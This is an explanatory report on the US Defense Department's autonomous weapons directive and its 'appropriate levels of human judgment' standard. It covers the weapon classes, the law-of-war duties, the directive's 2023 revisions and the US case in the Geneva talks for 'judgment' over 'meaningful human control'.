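# The US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force

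## The directive, the phrase and the weapons it covers

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the main American policy on weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no further help from a person. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive sets conditions on how the armed forces design, test, approve and use these weapons. It does not ban any of them, although a number of news reports have interpreted it as a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

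The disputed requirement is a single sentence in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which states that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems "will be designed to allow commanders and operators ...". The words from "appropriate" onward became the American standard. The sentence is the same in the 2012 version, except that it has "shall" instead of "will". Neither version's glossary has an entry for "appropriate" or "judgment".

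The sentence is a design rule that requires the people who build and buy a weapon to make human judgment possible. A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a force may fire).

### The document and its versions

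A Pentagon directive is an internal order that sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority, under the current rules in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026). "Department of War" is a secondary name that the department has used since an executive order of September 2025. Apart from some organisational charters, only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can approve a directive. It applies to the department's own components, including the Secretary's office, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defence agencies. To direct the public or another government agency, the department has to publish a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. So the directive applies to an Army programme office, but it affects a manufacturer only through the contracts and approvals of the office that is buying.

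Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012. It was to expire on 21 November 2022 unless the department reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current within five years. On 8 May 2017 the department made a minor change that, according to its summary, only updated office titles and references. The amended version also lacks the expiry clause. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the reissue that took effect on 25 January 2023, two months after the original would have expired.

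The 2023 version may soon be replaced. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to a Bloomberg story that Formosa Deportiva published in Spanish as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. The department's 2026 rules limit a directive of this kind to 12 pages and forbid it to contain procedures. The 2023 text has 24 pages, several of which set out step by step what senior officials must verify before they approve a weapon. Unless the department waives those rules, that material would probably have to move into a lower-ranking document, such as an instruction, which an under secretary can sign.

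### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does, and in particular by who selects the target. The 2023 glossary defines selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement", meaning attack. As the Congressional Research Service notes, technological sophistication is not the main test, and a very advanced missile can belong to a less autonomous class than a fairly simple drone. The directive does not assign named weapons to its classes, so this report classifies the examples below by how each weapon works.

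A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is one that, once activated, engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. With the American AIM-120 air-to-air missile, for example, the pilot picks out an aircraft on radar and fires. The missile flies towards the aircraft's expected position, switches on its own small radar near the end, and homes in. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack.

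The directive's glossary counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The hardware does not have to guarantee this, so the missile might hit a second aircraft that strays into view. A missile's class therefore depends partly on how people use it. If a crew launched the same missile without choosing a target, the missile would be selecting the target itself. For that reason, the directive also requires combatant commands to get specific approval before using a weapon in ways its class does not allow.

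An **autonomous weapon system** is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The usual example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that a crew launches towards an area where it circles, searches for enemy radar, and dives on a radar it detects. The directive does not cover the Harpy, which is a foreign weapon. The Harpy still fits the definition well, because it selects which radar to attack after the crew has chosen the area and the kind of target.

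The 2012 directive left unclear how much a person has to decide before a target counts as "selected", because it used the term "specific target group" without defining it. Under the 2023 glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft is a specific target group, but a general class of targets or a model of tank is not. If an officer sends a guided weapon against four tanks crossing a bridge, the officer has selected the targets and the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the officer instead sends a munition to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley, the munition is autonomous, even though a person chose the model, the valley and the time.

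An **operator-supervised weapon** is an autonomous weapon that a person can stop before damage becomes unacceptable. The definition counts it as autonomous because it can fire without anyone's permission. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on American warships detects an incoming missile, assesses whether it is a threat and opens fire, but the crew can stop it. A sea-skimming missile may hit within seconds of being detected, too soon for a sailor to approve each burst.

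A Congressional Research Service primer matches these classes to the popular descriptions of a human as "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (operator-supervised) or "out of the loop" (autonomous with no supervisor). It quotes the 2012 definitions, which use "human operator" where the 2023 text uses "operator". The change makes little difference because the 2023 glossary still defines an operator as a person.

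A revision to the meaning of target selection may matter more. The 2012 directive defined it as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and the 2023 directive defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. But semi-autonomous weapons are also allowed to identify *potential* targets, so the boundary between them and autonomous weapons now rests on the difference between a potential target and a target for engagement, which can be thin in practice. For example, a screen might show an operator one candidate and allow a few seconds to press a button. The operator formally selects the target, but how much they really select depends on what they know and how long they have to think, and the definitions measure neither. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as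 a critical gap, and argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than starting again.

The scrutiny a weapon gets depends on its class. Only autonomous weapons face the senior review, in which top officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some defensive and non-lethal autonomous weapons from this review. The standard itself applies to every class, including both the AIM-120 and weapons like the Harpy.

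### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers the whole life of a weapon, from design through testing to use in combat. It covers force that does not kill and force that strikes nothing physically, such as the jamming of a radar. The 2023 version then excludes seven things:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities;
- unarmed platforms, whether the operator is on board or far away;
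- unguided munitions, such as ordinary shells and bombs;
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by wire or laser;
- mines;
- unexploded ordnance;
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

The directive's exclusion of mines is odd because a mine goes off without anyone choosing its victim, which comes close to the definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive gives no reason for the exclusion. Other rules cover mines, including a treaty protocol to which the United States is a party.

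The 2023 version of the directive added the exclusion of systems that are not weapons, which is relevant to software that proposes targets to a headquarters but does not fire. The directive applies when target-finding is a function of a weapon. A program that ranks targets on a staff officer's screen, for a crewed aircraft to attack later, seems to fall outside it, although the text does not address this case directly and relies on the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms to define "weapon system". In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an English version of the Bloomberg story.

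### The law of war and the Geneva talks

The directive refers repeatedly to the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, and three duties under that law recur throughout the debate over autonomous weapons. The fullest statement of these duties is in the first Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified that treaty, but it accepts the core of all three duties as binding on its forces.

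The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objects. A weapon that selects its own targets has to tell these apart from civilians and civilian objects. This is fairly easy for a munition that hunts air-defence radars, because few civilian objects give off similar signals, but much harder for one that looks for armed men in a village, where a shepherd with a rifle can look just like a fighter.

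Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage that the attacker anticipates. No formula determines what is excessive, and the answer can change within minutes, for example if a commander approves a strike on a lorry on an empty road and a bus then pulls up behind it.

The principle of precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians. They must check that the target is what they believe it to be, choose means and timing that reduce the harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Calling off an attack is harder with an autonomous weapon because there may be nobody watching when it selects a target.

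Governments have argued about how these duties apply to autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or needlessly cruel effects. Its protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Informal meetings on lethal autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts, the Geneva expert group, took over in 2017. The CCW operates by consensus, so a single government can hold up a text. The Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition of these weapons, so the classes in the directive are American terms for American forces. It counts about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations that have called for a pre-emptive ban, which the United States does not support.

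Many of the states and campaigners who want binding rules use a rival phrase, "meaningful human control", meaning that people must have real control over the use of force. The United States has preferred the word "judgment".

The Pentagon says its wording is deliberately flexible because the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon and the fight. Critics call the phrase empty, arguing that a standard with no stated minimum rules nothing out. Some officials and others want the policy loosened because they fear that the United States will fall behind rivals with fewer scruples. A revised targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it, shows that official thinking has moved in their direction. It warns that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, NDTV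 reported, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", although the directive does not require this.

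## What the Pentagon means by the phrase

The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment," so the meaning has to come from official explanations and the other requirements in the 2023 text. Together these make it fairly clear that people must decide whether and how to use force, and must understand the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, but do not have to approve each target.

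### The phrase word by word

A US government white paper from August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every situation. The right level can differ between weapons, domains of warfare such as land and sea, types of warfare and operational settings, and between the functions of a single weapon. For example, a person has to think about what a missile will hit but does not need to supervise how it moves its fins.

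The best argument for this flexibility is that any single level of judgment would be wrong for some weapons or situations. The Phalanx gun may have only seconds to stop a missile heading for a ship, while an air strike on a house in a town leaves time to study recent images and ask who is inside. A rule that required that much study before every shot would let the missile reach the ship, and a rule loose enough for the Phalanx would let a machine choose which houses to bomb. Separate minimums for different kinds of weapon would also avoid this problem, but the directive instead keeps one general sentence and leaves the amount of judgment to people who know the weapon and the circumstances.

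"Levels" seems to mean amounts, since the white paper treats the level of judgment as higher in some cases than in others. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update, left the word out when he described the requirement to reporters as "appropriate human judgment", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). But the judgment can also come from different levels of the chain of command, because the sentence names both commanders and operators. A commander might choose the area, the hours and the kind of target, and an operator might then watch the weapon and stop it if something goes wrong.

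Designers also make important decisions. An engineer who chooses which radar signals a munition may attack has decided many cases before any war begins. The directive's sentence on human judgment mentions only commanders and operators, but the directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI to weapons that use it, and those principles cover designers. The "Responsible" principle requires the department's personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. A designer's judgment probably cannot replace a commander's, however. If the designers had decided everything except whether to switch the weapon on, and left only that to the commander, the weapon would be hard to reconcile with a sentence about commanders and operators.

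"Human judgment" means that people take part in deciding "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. The most common mistake is to read the phrase as requiring manual control. For example, an air force might send radar-hunting munitions ahead of its bombers to clear a path. An officer decides whether the raid justifies the attack, which stretch of coast the munitions will search, at what hour, and how many to send. On the Pentagon's reading, the officer has exercised judgment over the use of force even though no person picks out the individual radars. The officer must also determine that the attack complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

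In the standard, "the use of force" must refer to a wider decision than each shot, such as the decision to launch an attack. The standard applies to autonomous weapons, which by definition choose their own targets. If it required human judgment over each shot, no autonomous weapon could ever meet it, and the directive's procedure for approving such weapons would have no purpose. The rules for the senior review also support this reading. Before development starts, the reviewing officials must verify that the design allows human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", so judgment during planning counts.

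### The clauses that give the phrase content

On this reading, a commander often judges an attack before the weapon has found a target. The decision is therefore partly a prediction, and it is only as good as the commander's knowledge of how the weapon behaves. Most of the detailed requirements in the Department of Defense's 2023 directive are meant to make that prediction reliable.

Weapons must go through verification (checking that the system meets its specification), validation (checking that it does what its users need), and realistic trials against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their behaviour to defeat the weapon. For example, enemy crews who learn that a munition homes in on hot engines may light stoves under tarpaulins as decoys, and a trial against parked tanks would not reveal this weakness. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody designed or expected.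 For weapons that use AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data.

The testing duties continue after a weapon is fielded. Changes to the system require new tests to confirm that the safety features still work, and the military service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. Horowitz said that the directive does not cover science and technology work, which a later Breaking Defense report described as laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments.

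The directive accepts some risk of failure. Its glossary defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. To "minimize" failures is to reduce such engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The glossary adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since never firing a weapon would prevent it from hitting the wrong target, but the directive gives no figure for the acceptable level.

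The armed forces must have "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and within other relevant constraints. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A munition that finds no target in its assigned valley therefore may not search the next valley without that input.

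This clause is important to the Pentagon's reading because it ties what the weapon does to what a person meant it to do. But many militaries want autonomous weapons for places where the enemy jams radio links, and a munition without a link cannot ask for input, so the clause leaves it only the option of stopping. The clause also takes the commander's intentions as given. It keeps a weapon inside the area the commander chose but does not limit how large that area may be.

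The directive requires controls and displays to be "readily understandable to trained operators". They must show what the operator has to do, what the system will do and the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules matter most for weapons with several modes. Paul Scharre noted in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), his annotated edition of the directive, that the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot can run with more or less autonomy. A crew that thinks its launcher is waiting for permission to fire, when it is in an automatic mode, cannot exercise judgment over its targets.

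The rule about switching functions off does not explicitly require a way to recall a munition in flight. The AI principles come closer, since their "Governable" principle requires engineers to build AI capabilities so that it is possible "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". That requirement depends on the technology inside a weapon, so it would cover a munition that recognises tanks through machine learning but might not cover a radar-hunting munition that runs on conventional software, even if both choose their own targets.

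The armed services must certify that operators are trained in a weapon's capabilities and the procedures for using it, so that they can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. The services must also ensure that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Commanders therefore need to know how to launch the weapon and when it may fail, for example in fog.

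**Appropriate care.** The people involved in an attack must use weapons with "appropriate care" and within the law. This duty might cover a general who approves a type of munition for a campaign, a battalion commander who orders a launch and the crew that carries it out. The commanders who run operations must also use each weapon in a way consistent with its design, testing, certification, operator training and approval. If the services tested a munition only in open desert, a commander who sent it over a city would probably breach this rule.

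The Pentagon treats judgment and care as separate requirements, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* lists them one after the other. The Congressional Research Service combines them by counting the decision that a weapon will be used with appropriate care as part of human judgment. The difference matters when a commander makes a careless decision with a well-designed weapon. The weapon may satisfy the design rule because it allowed the commander to exercise judgment, and only the duty of care covers the commander's failure to do so. The directive does not define "appropriate care" either. The most definite limits on what a commander may do come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, which apply to every weapon.

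### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and his annotations compare the old and new versions clause by clause. He found no change to the standard itself, and wrote that a change would have been "very significant" because the phrase is central to the American position in international talks. He found changes in the surrounding clauses, and the table lists those that bear on human judgment.

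| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same words |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons perform as required | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Technology and data | No such requirement | Relevant personnel must be able to understand, audit and explain them |
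| Check before development | Design allows human judgment | Design allows it in the way the armed forces plan to use the weapon |
| Risk to people and things that are not targets | No separate check | Officials check how the design and planned use deal with it |
| "Minimizing" failures | No explanation of the term | Reducing them to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission |
| Weapons already in service | Less provision for monitoring | Monitoring for changes that could cause failures |

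The new limit on area is probably the most important addition. Scharre concluded that the Pentagon "cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography". That is correct, but the bounds depend on the commander's intentions, so the area can still be very large. The check on planned use also matters. A munition that is safe over open sea may be dangerous over a port, so nobody can judge it properly from its design alone.

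Scharre describes "provide sufficient confidence" as a softer requirement than "ensure". Testers could not meet the old requirement, especially for machine-learning software, because no set of trials can cover every scene that a sensor might encounter in a war. The new wording reflects this limit more accurately, but it gives officials more room to approve a weapon despite known doubts. The 2023 directive instructs the Pentagon's research chief to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it does not contain the thresholds. Scharre expected them to help settle how safe a weapon must be.

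The 2023 glossary changes the definition of failure less than it appears to. It keeps much the same list of causes as the 2012 directive, which, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, included human error, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. It adds that minimising failures means reducing them to an acceptable level.

People with different views of the policy agree that the update did not change its core. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" and attributed its timing to a rule requiring the department to reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years. He and Scharre both worked on the policy, so they might be expected to understate any weakening or stress its continuity. But Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, also found that the new version "revises, but does not radically change"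 the original.

The next revision is less predictable. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires it within 90 days and also requires a review every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the revision was due in early September. No new version appears to have come out by early October.

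The memorandum does not mention human judgment, but it requires AI systems for national security to be "controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". If the Pentagon applied this literally to a munition that flies beyond radio contact, it would be stricter than the current standard, because nobody could monitor or correct the munition in flight. The Pentagon seems unlikely to apply it that way, because the memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI.

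### An invented example: one munition, two missions

The following case is invented, but real weapons come close to it. The Harpy, for instance, can stay over an area for up to nine hours, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

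A brigade commander has ten loitering munitions, which circle over an area, search for armoured vehicles and dive on any they find. Nobody approves the individual attacks. The munitions are autonomous weapons under the directive because the commander chooses a kind of vehicle rather than particular vehicles.

On the first mission, the commander sends the munitions into a box 5 km on each side for 20 minutes. A reconnaissance drone has just filmed the whole box. The footage shows twelve enemy armoured vehicles at the edge of a wood, about 20 civilian vehicles on one road, and a farm that looks empty. All friendly troops are outside the box. On the second mission, the commander sends the same munitions into a box 50 km on each side for 12 hours.

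| | Small box | Large box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 25 square km | 2,500 square km | 100 |
| Duration | 20 minutes | 720 minutes | 36 |
| Area multiplied by duration | About 8 square km-hours | 30,000 square km-hours | 3,600 |
| Distance a car covers at 60 km/h during the mission | 20 km | 720 km | 36 |

The large box has sides ten times longer, so its area is a hundred times as large, nearly that of Luxembourg.

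With the small box, the commander can compare the number of enemy vehicles with the number of munitions, check what stands near the wood, and estimate the likely harm to civilians. A car 20 km away could reach the box before the mission ends, but only a few roads lead in, and the drone can watch them or the commander can wait until the traffic clears. The information behind the commander's decision will still be mostly accurate when the munitions strike.

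In the large box, much of what the commander knows will go out of date. Film of the area at launch shows little about who will be on its roads ten hours later. Refugees may leave a town, friendly troops may advance into the box, an enemy unit may surrender, or a tank crew may park beside a school. The commander can know general facts, such as where the towns are and that enemy armour uses the area. But proportionality requires estimating the harm each attack may cause to civilians, and the commander does not know where or when the attacks will happen.

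The size of the area also affects how many mistakes to expect from a weapon with a given test result. Suppose the munitions mistake one civilian vehicle in every 1,000 for an armoured one, and that they examine every vehicle in the box once. With 20 civilian vehicles in the small box, the chance of any mistake is about 2 per cent. If civilian traffic is equally dense in the large box, it contains 2,000 civilian vehicles, and the commander should expect two mistakes. That estimate leaves out vehicles that drive in over the following 12 hours. The weapon is equally reliable in both cases, so meeting the testing clauses is not enough to show that a launch is appropriate.

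Both missions could satisfy the clause on time and area, since the munitions stay within the area and hours the commander intended. The duty to stop or ask for input would not help much either. It applies when a munition cannot keep to its constraints, so a bus pulling up beside a tank would trigger it only if the commander had set a constraint about nearby vehicles and the munition could detect a breach.

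The other requirements do distinguish between the missions. If the services tested the munitions only on short daylight flights, a 12-hour mission that runs into the night would be inconsistent with that testing. Training should have taught the commander the error rate and what it implies over a large area. Most importantly, the duty of care and the law of war apply to the decision to launch, and a 12-hour search over a populated region would be very hard to defend under either.

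A commander with the same military aim could split the large mission into many short ones with fresh images before each, keep the munitions away from towns, or require human approval for strikes wherever a radio link works. The same 50 km box might be acceptable over empty desert, where the commander could be confident for 12 hours that no civilians would appear. The word "appropriate" is useful because a fixed limit on area or time would treat the desert and the towns alike. But the directive does not specify the point between 20 minutes and 12 hours at which a commander knows too little, and two careful officers could disagree about it.

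### "A human is always in the loop"

Pentagon officials sometimes describe a much stricter rule than the one in the directive. In June 2026 a department official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that the directive maintains that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The 2023 directive does not use the phrase "in the loop", which usually describes semi-autonomous weapons. The directive also permits autonomous weapons.

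The statement can be read more generously. The same official spoke of "critical operational decisions", which certainly include the decision to launch a munition. If "in the loop" means only that a person decides to use the weapon and answers for the result, the statement fits the Pentagon's reading of human judgment. But most people who hear it will picture someone approving each strike, and the directive allows the Pentagon to develop and field a weapon that works without that approval if it meets the other requirements.

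The confusion predates the current administration. In his 2022 commentary for CSIS, Allen quoted Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones and said in 2021 that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point". Allen replied that no Pentagon policy contained such a requirement. He also quoted General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, who said that for lethal attacks on people "you have to have a human in that decision-making process". Murray may have been stricter than the policy rather than mistaken about it, because he was describing where he himself drew the line and added that he thought it was well within current policy. The news outlet that reported his remark wrongly presented the requirement as official policy.

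Allen was particularly struck by Pelini's mistake because it concerned the colonel's own job. The policy allowed the kind of autonomous defence against drones that Pelini believed it forbade, and exempted it from the senior review. An officer who holds that belief may never ask for a weapon that the rules permit. Members of the public who accept the 2026 statement at face value may make the opposite mistake of believing that the directive already guarantees a human decision behind every strike.

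## Why the United States says judgment and not control

Many governments want a binding rule that a human must always be in the loop. American diplomats in Geneva have argued against such a rule for ten years. They accept that people must be accountable for the use of force, but they want the texts to use the term human "judgment" rather than human "control", and much of the argument has been about that choice of word.

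Meier (2016) gave an early version of the case in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, his opening statement for the American delegation at an informal meeting. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) He argued that "meaningful human control" was subjective and therefore hard to understand. He found "appropriate levels of human judgment" more useful because, he said, the relationship between people and a weapon extends throughout its development and use, not only the decision to engage a target.

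Both points are weak. "Appropriate" is at least as subjective as "meaningful". People can also exercise control before the last moment, since an engineer who caps a munition's flight time and an officer who draws its search area both control what it does. The United States made better arguments later, in three papers it submitted to the Geneva expert group between 2017 and 2019.

### The operator who presses a button

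The most detailed of the three is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). Its central argument is that an operator can control every function of a weapon and still approve strikes by reflex, pressing a button each time the machine recommends one. Such an operator has control but exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". If the aim is for someone to think before force is used, a rule about control sets the wrong requirement.

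Both premises are sound, and the war in Gaza has made them easier to accept. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani on a West Point website, describes Israeli officers who spent as little as twenty seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a target. The program reportedly had an error rate of about 10 per cent. Because a human approved each strike, the strikes would pass a test of human control that only checked for approval.

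The two authors, however, use the Lavender case to criticize the US position, arguing that even "appropriate levels of human judgment" can shrink to a formality under a heavy load of machine-generated targets. The directive would not clearly have prevented this. Lavender proposed targets but did not fire at them, so it probably falls outside the directive. Even for a weapon the directive covers, the standard governs only the design, so only the separate duty of care would cover a careless approval.

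Another American paper, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), offers a better test of judgment than the standard itself does. It gives three considerations for deciding whether a person may reasonably rely on a machine's assessment that something is a lawful target: how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether the operator weighs its assessment properly against other information, and how urgent the decision is. An operator may reasonably approve a machine's advice quickly when rockets are in the air and intelligence reports support it. Approving a strike on a man at home with his family after twenty seconds, based on a program that is wrong one time in ten, would be very hard to defend on any of the three.

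Defenders of meaningful human control reply that their term already excludes the button example. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the expert group that states added words such as "meaningful" or "effective" so that control would not be illusory. The case for control also rests on judgment. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, argues that people should decide on force because they have "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. On this view, an operator who presses a button by reflex does not have meaningful control, because the operator has not exercised judgment.

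The reply works, because the American example defeats a rule that asks only for "human control", and few people in Geneva want so bare a rule. The example also depends on an uneven comparison between judgment over *the use of force* and control over *the weapon*. If both terms applied to the use of force, much of the contrast would disappear. The 2018 paper itself contains the claim that "smart" weapons have increased "the degree of control that States exercise over the use of force", so Washington favours control in that sense.

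### Machines that carry out intentions better

In the 2018 paper, the United States also argues that insisting on hands-on control could cause more unintended harm. Its aim is for weapons to do what commanders intend, and it says a machine sometimes achieves this better than a person with a hand on the controls.

One of its examples is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which is not a weapon. The system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. It shows that a machine can carry out a pilot's intention while he is not in control. But this is an easy case, because every pilot wants to avoid the ground and the system has no contentious decision to make. Distinguishing a fighter's lorry from a farmer's is harder for a munition, and the officer who launched it may have had no view about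 that particular lorry.

The paper's examples of weapons range from easy to hard in the same way. With the Hellfire and Javelin missiles, a person picks out the target and the missile steers itself to it. Hardly anyone objects to that. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) asked states to keep the selection of targets and every individual attack under meaningful human control, and a missile that steers itself towards a tank that a soldier chose leaves both under such control.

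Two weapons closer to the dispute are HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar emissions, and the SMArt 155, a German artillery shell whose submunitions search for armoured vehicles below them. Both can sense a category of target and guide themselves to it. The United States maintains that even with these weapons no decision passes from people to machines, because the programming carries out the intentions of the forces that fire them. This argument is more convincing for air-defence radars, where the programmed category nearly matches the intended one, than for most other targets, where it does not.

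The 2019 paper goes further. Suppose a commander must keep enemy forces out of a mountain pass, traditionally done with a marked minefield or artillery fire. An autonomous weapon that could recognise enemy forces might kill fewer civilians than either, and the United States suggests that the law's duty of precaution might even favour it. This is persuasive against those two alternatives, but a minefield also involves no human decision at the moment of harm, and artillery is imprecise. If the alternative were a drone whose crew looked at each vehicle before firing, the autonomous weapon might well be the worse option, and a rule requiring human control would push the commander towards the drone.

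Accidents with existing weapons do not settle whether judgment or control is the better standard. In 2003 Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The United States concludes from studies of Patriot accidents that operator error often causes such failures, and that better training and tactics could prevent them. Someone who favours control could cite the same accidents as evidence that crews defer to automation unless rules give them the time and means to question it. The two lessons are compatible, and the directive's requirements for clear displays and realistic training reflect both.

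### Whom the law binds

American lawyers rely most on the argument that distinction, proportionality and precaution are legal duties, which only people and states can owe. The Department of Defense made this argument in 2017, in a Geneva paper with the same title as the directive. Armed forces have used homing missiles for many years, and nobody has required the missile to determine whether its target is lawful. A newer weapon does not have to do so either, but the person who uses it must use it lawfully. Since the law does not prescribe any degree of control over machines, a control standard would add a requirement to the law.

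The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, its legal guide for US forces, also treats the rules on attacks as obligations of persons, not of weapons. The 2019 paper takes its wording of the three rules from the manual, where each rule begins with "Combatants". The manual gives the Pentagon's reading of the law, and other governments are free to reject that reading.

Militaries also apply the law as organisations, and they exercise much of the judgment behind an attack before anyone launches a weapon. This fits the American preference for judgment in planning. One commander may decide whether a warning is feasible, and a different unit may deliver it. The United States (2024) reported for an international Red Cross and Red Crescent conference that combatant commanders must have legal advisers review their plans and rules of engagement.

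Supporters of control accept the US premise that people, not machines, owe the legal duties. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft that the Geneva expert group has been negotiating, says that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". But supporters of control deny that the US conclusion follows, because they think people need enough control to perform their duties. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a disarmament group's newsletter on the talks, quotes a Swiss paper along these lines. Switzerland found it difficult to conceive of an autonomous weapon that could reliably comply with the law "without any human control in the use of force". That claim was about the technology of the time, and better machines could weaken it.

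In its statement *Autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross found it unclear whether human control during a weapon's development and deployment can make up for little or no control once the weapon is selecting and attacking targets. Better machines would not remove this difficulty. The American position depends on the earlier control being enough, at least in many cases.

The 2019 paper gives the American answer in its discussion of targets that the commander did not know about when activating the weapon. The commander can satisfy distinction by intending to hit only military objectives and using a weapon reliable enough to do so. For proportionality, the commander estimates in advance whether the risk to civilians from activating the weapon would be excessive. This is easy for a system that shoots down incoming rockets with rounds that destroy themselves in flight,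 because the risk is small and changes little from hour to hour. For a munition that searches for vehicles on roads, the estimate may be out of date before the munition finds a target.

One point in the paper counts against this answer. The United States observes that the law regulates "attacks", and that switching on a weapon may not be an attack. If the attack begins only when the munition finds a tank and dives, then the law requires an assessment of that dive, and nobody makes one. If the attack begins at launch, the commander did assess it, but a single "attack" may then cover hours of searching and many separate strikes. Much of the disagreement about control depends on which reading is right, and the paper leaves that question open.

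In the 2018 paper, the United States accepts that an attack on an authorised target may be "unintended" if the facts change significantly after the authorisation, for instance because the two sides have agreed a ceasefire. It relies on the directive's limits on the length of an engagement to deal with this. Those limits reduce the problem but do not remove it, because a ceasefire can begin five minutes after a launch.

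The 2019 paper supports the American view with its closest precedent, anti-tank mines. A commander who lays mines does not intend to destroy any specific tank, and the practice can still be lawful. But the CCW's protocol on mines adds particular duties to the general principles, such as recording minefields and warning civilians, largely because nobody is there when a mine goes off. So the precedent supports treating autonomous weapons as lawful in principle, but also having special rules for them.

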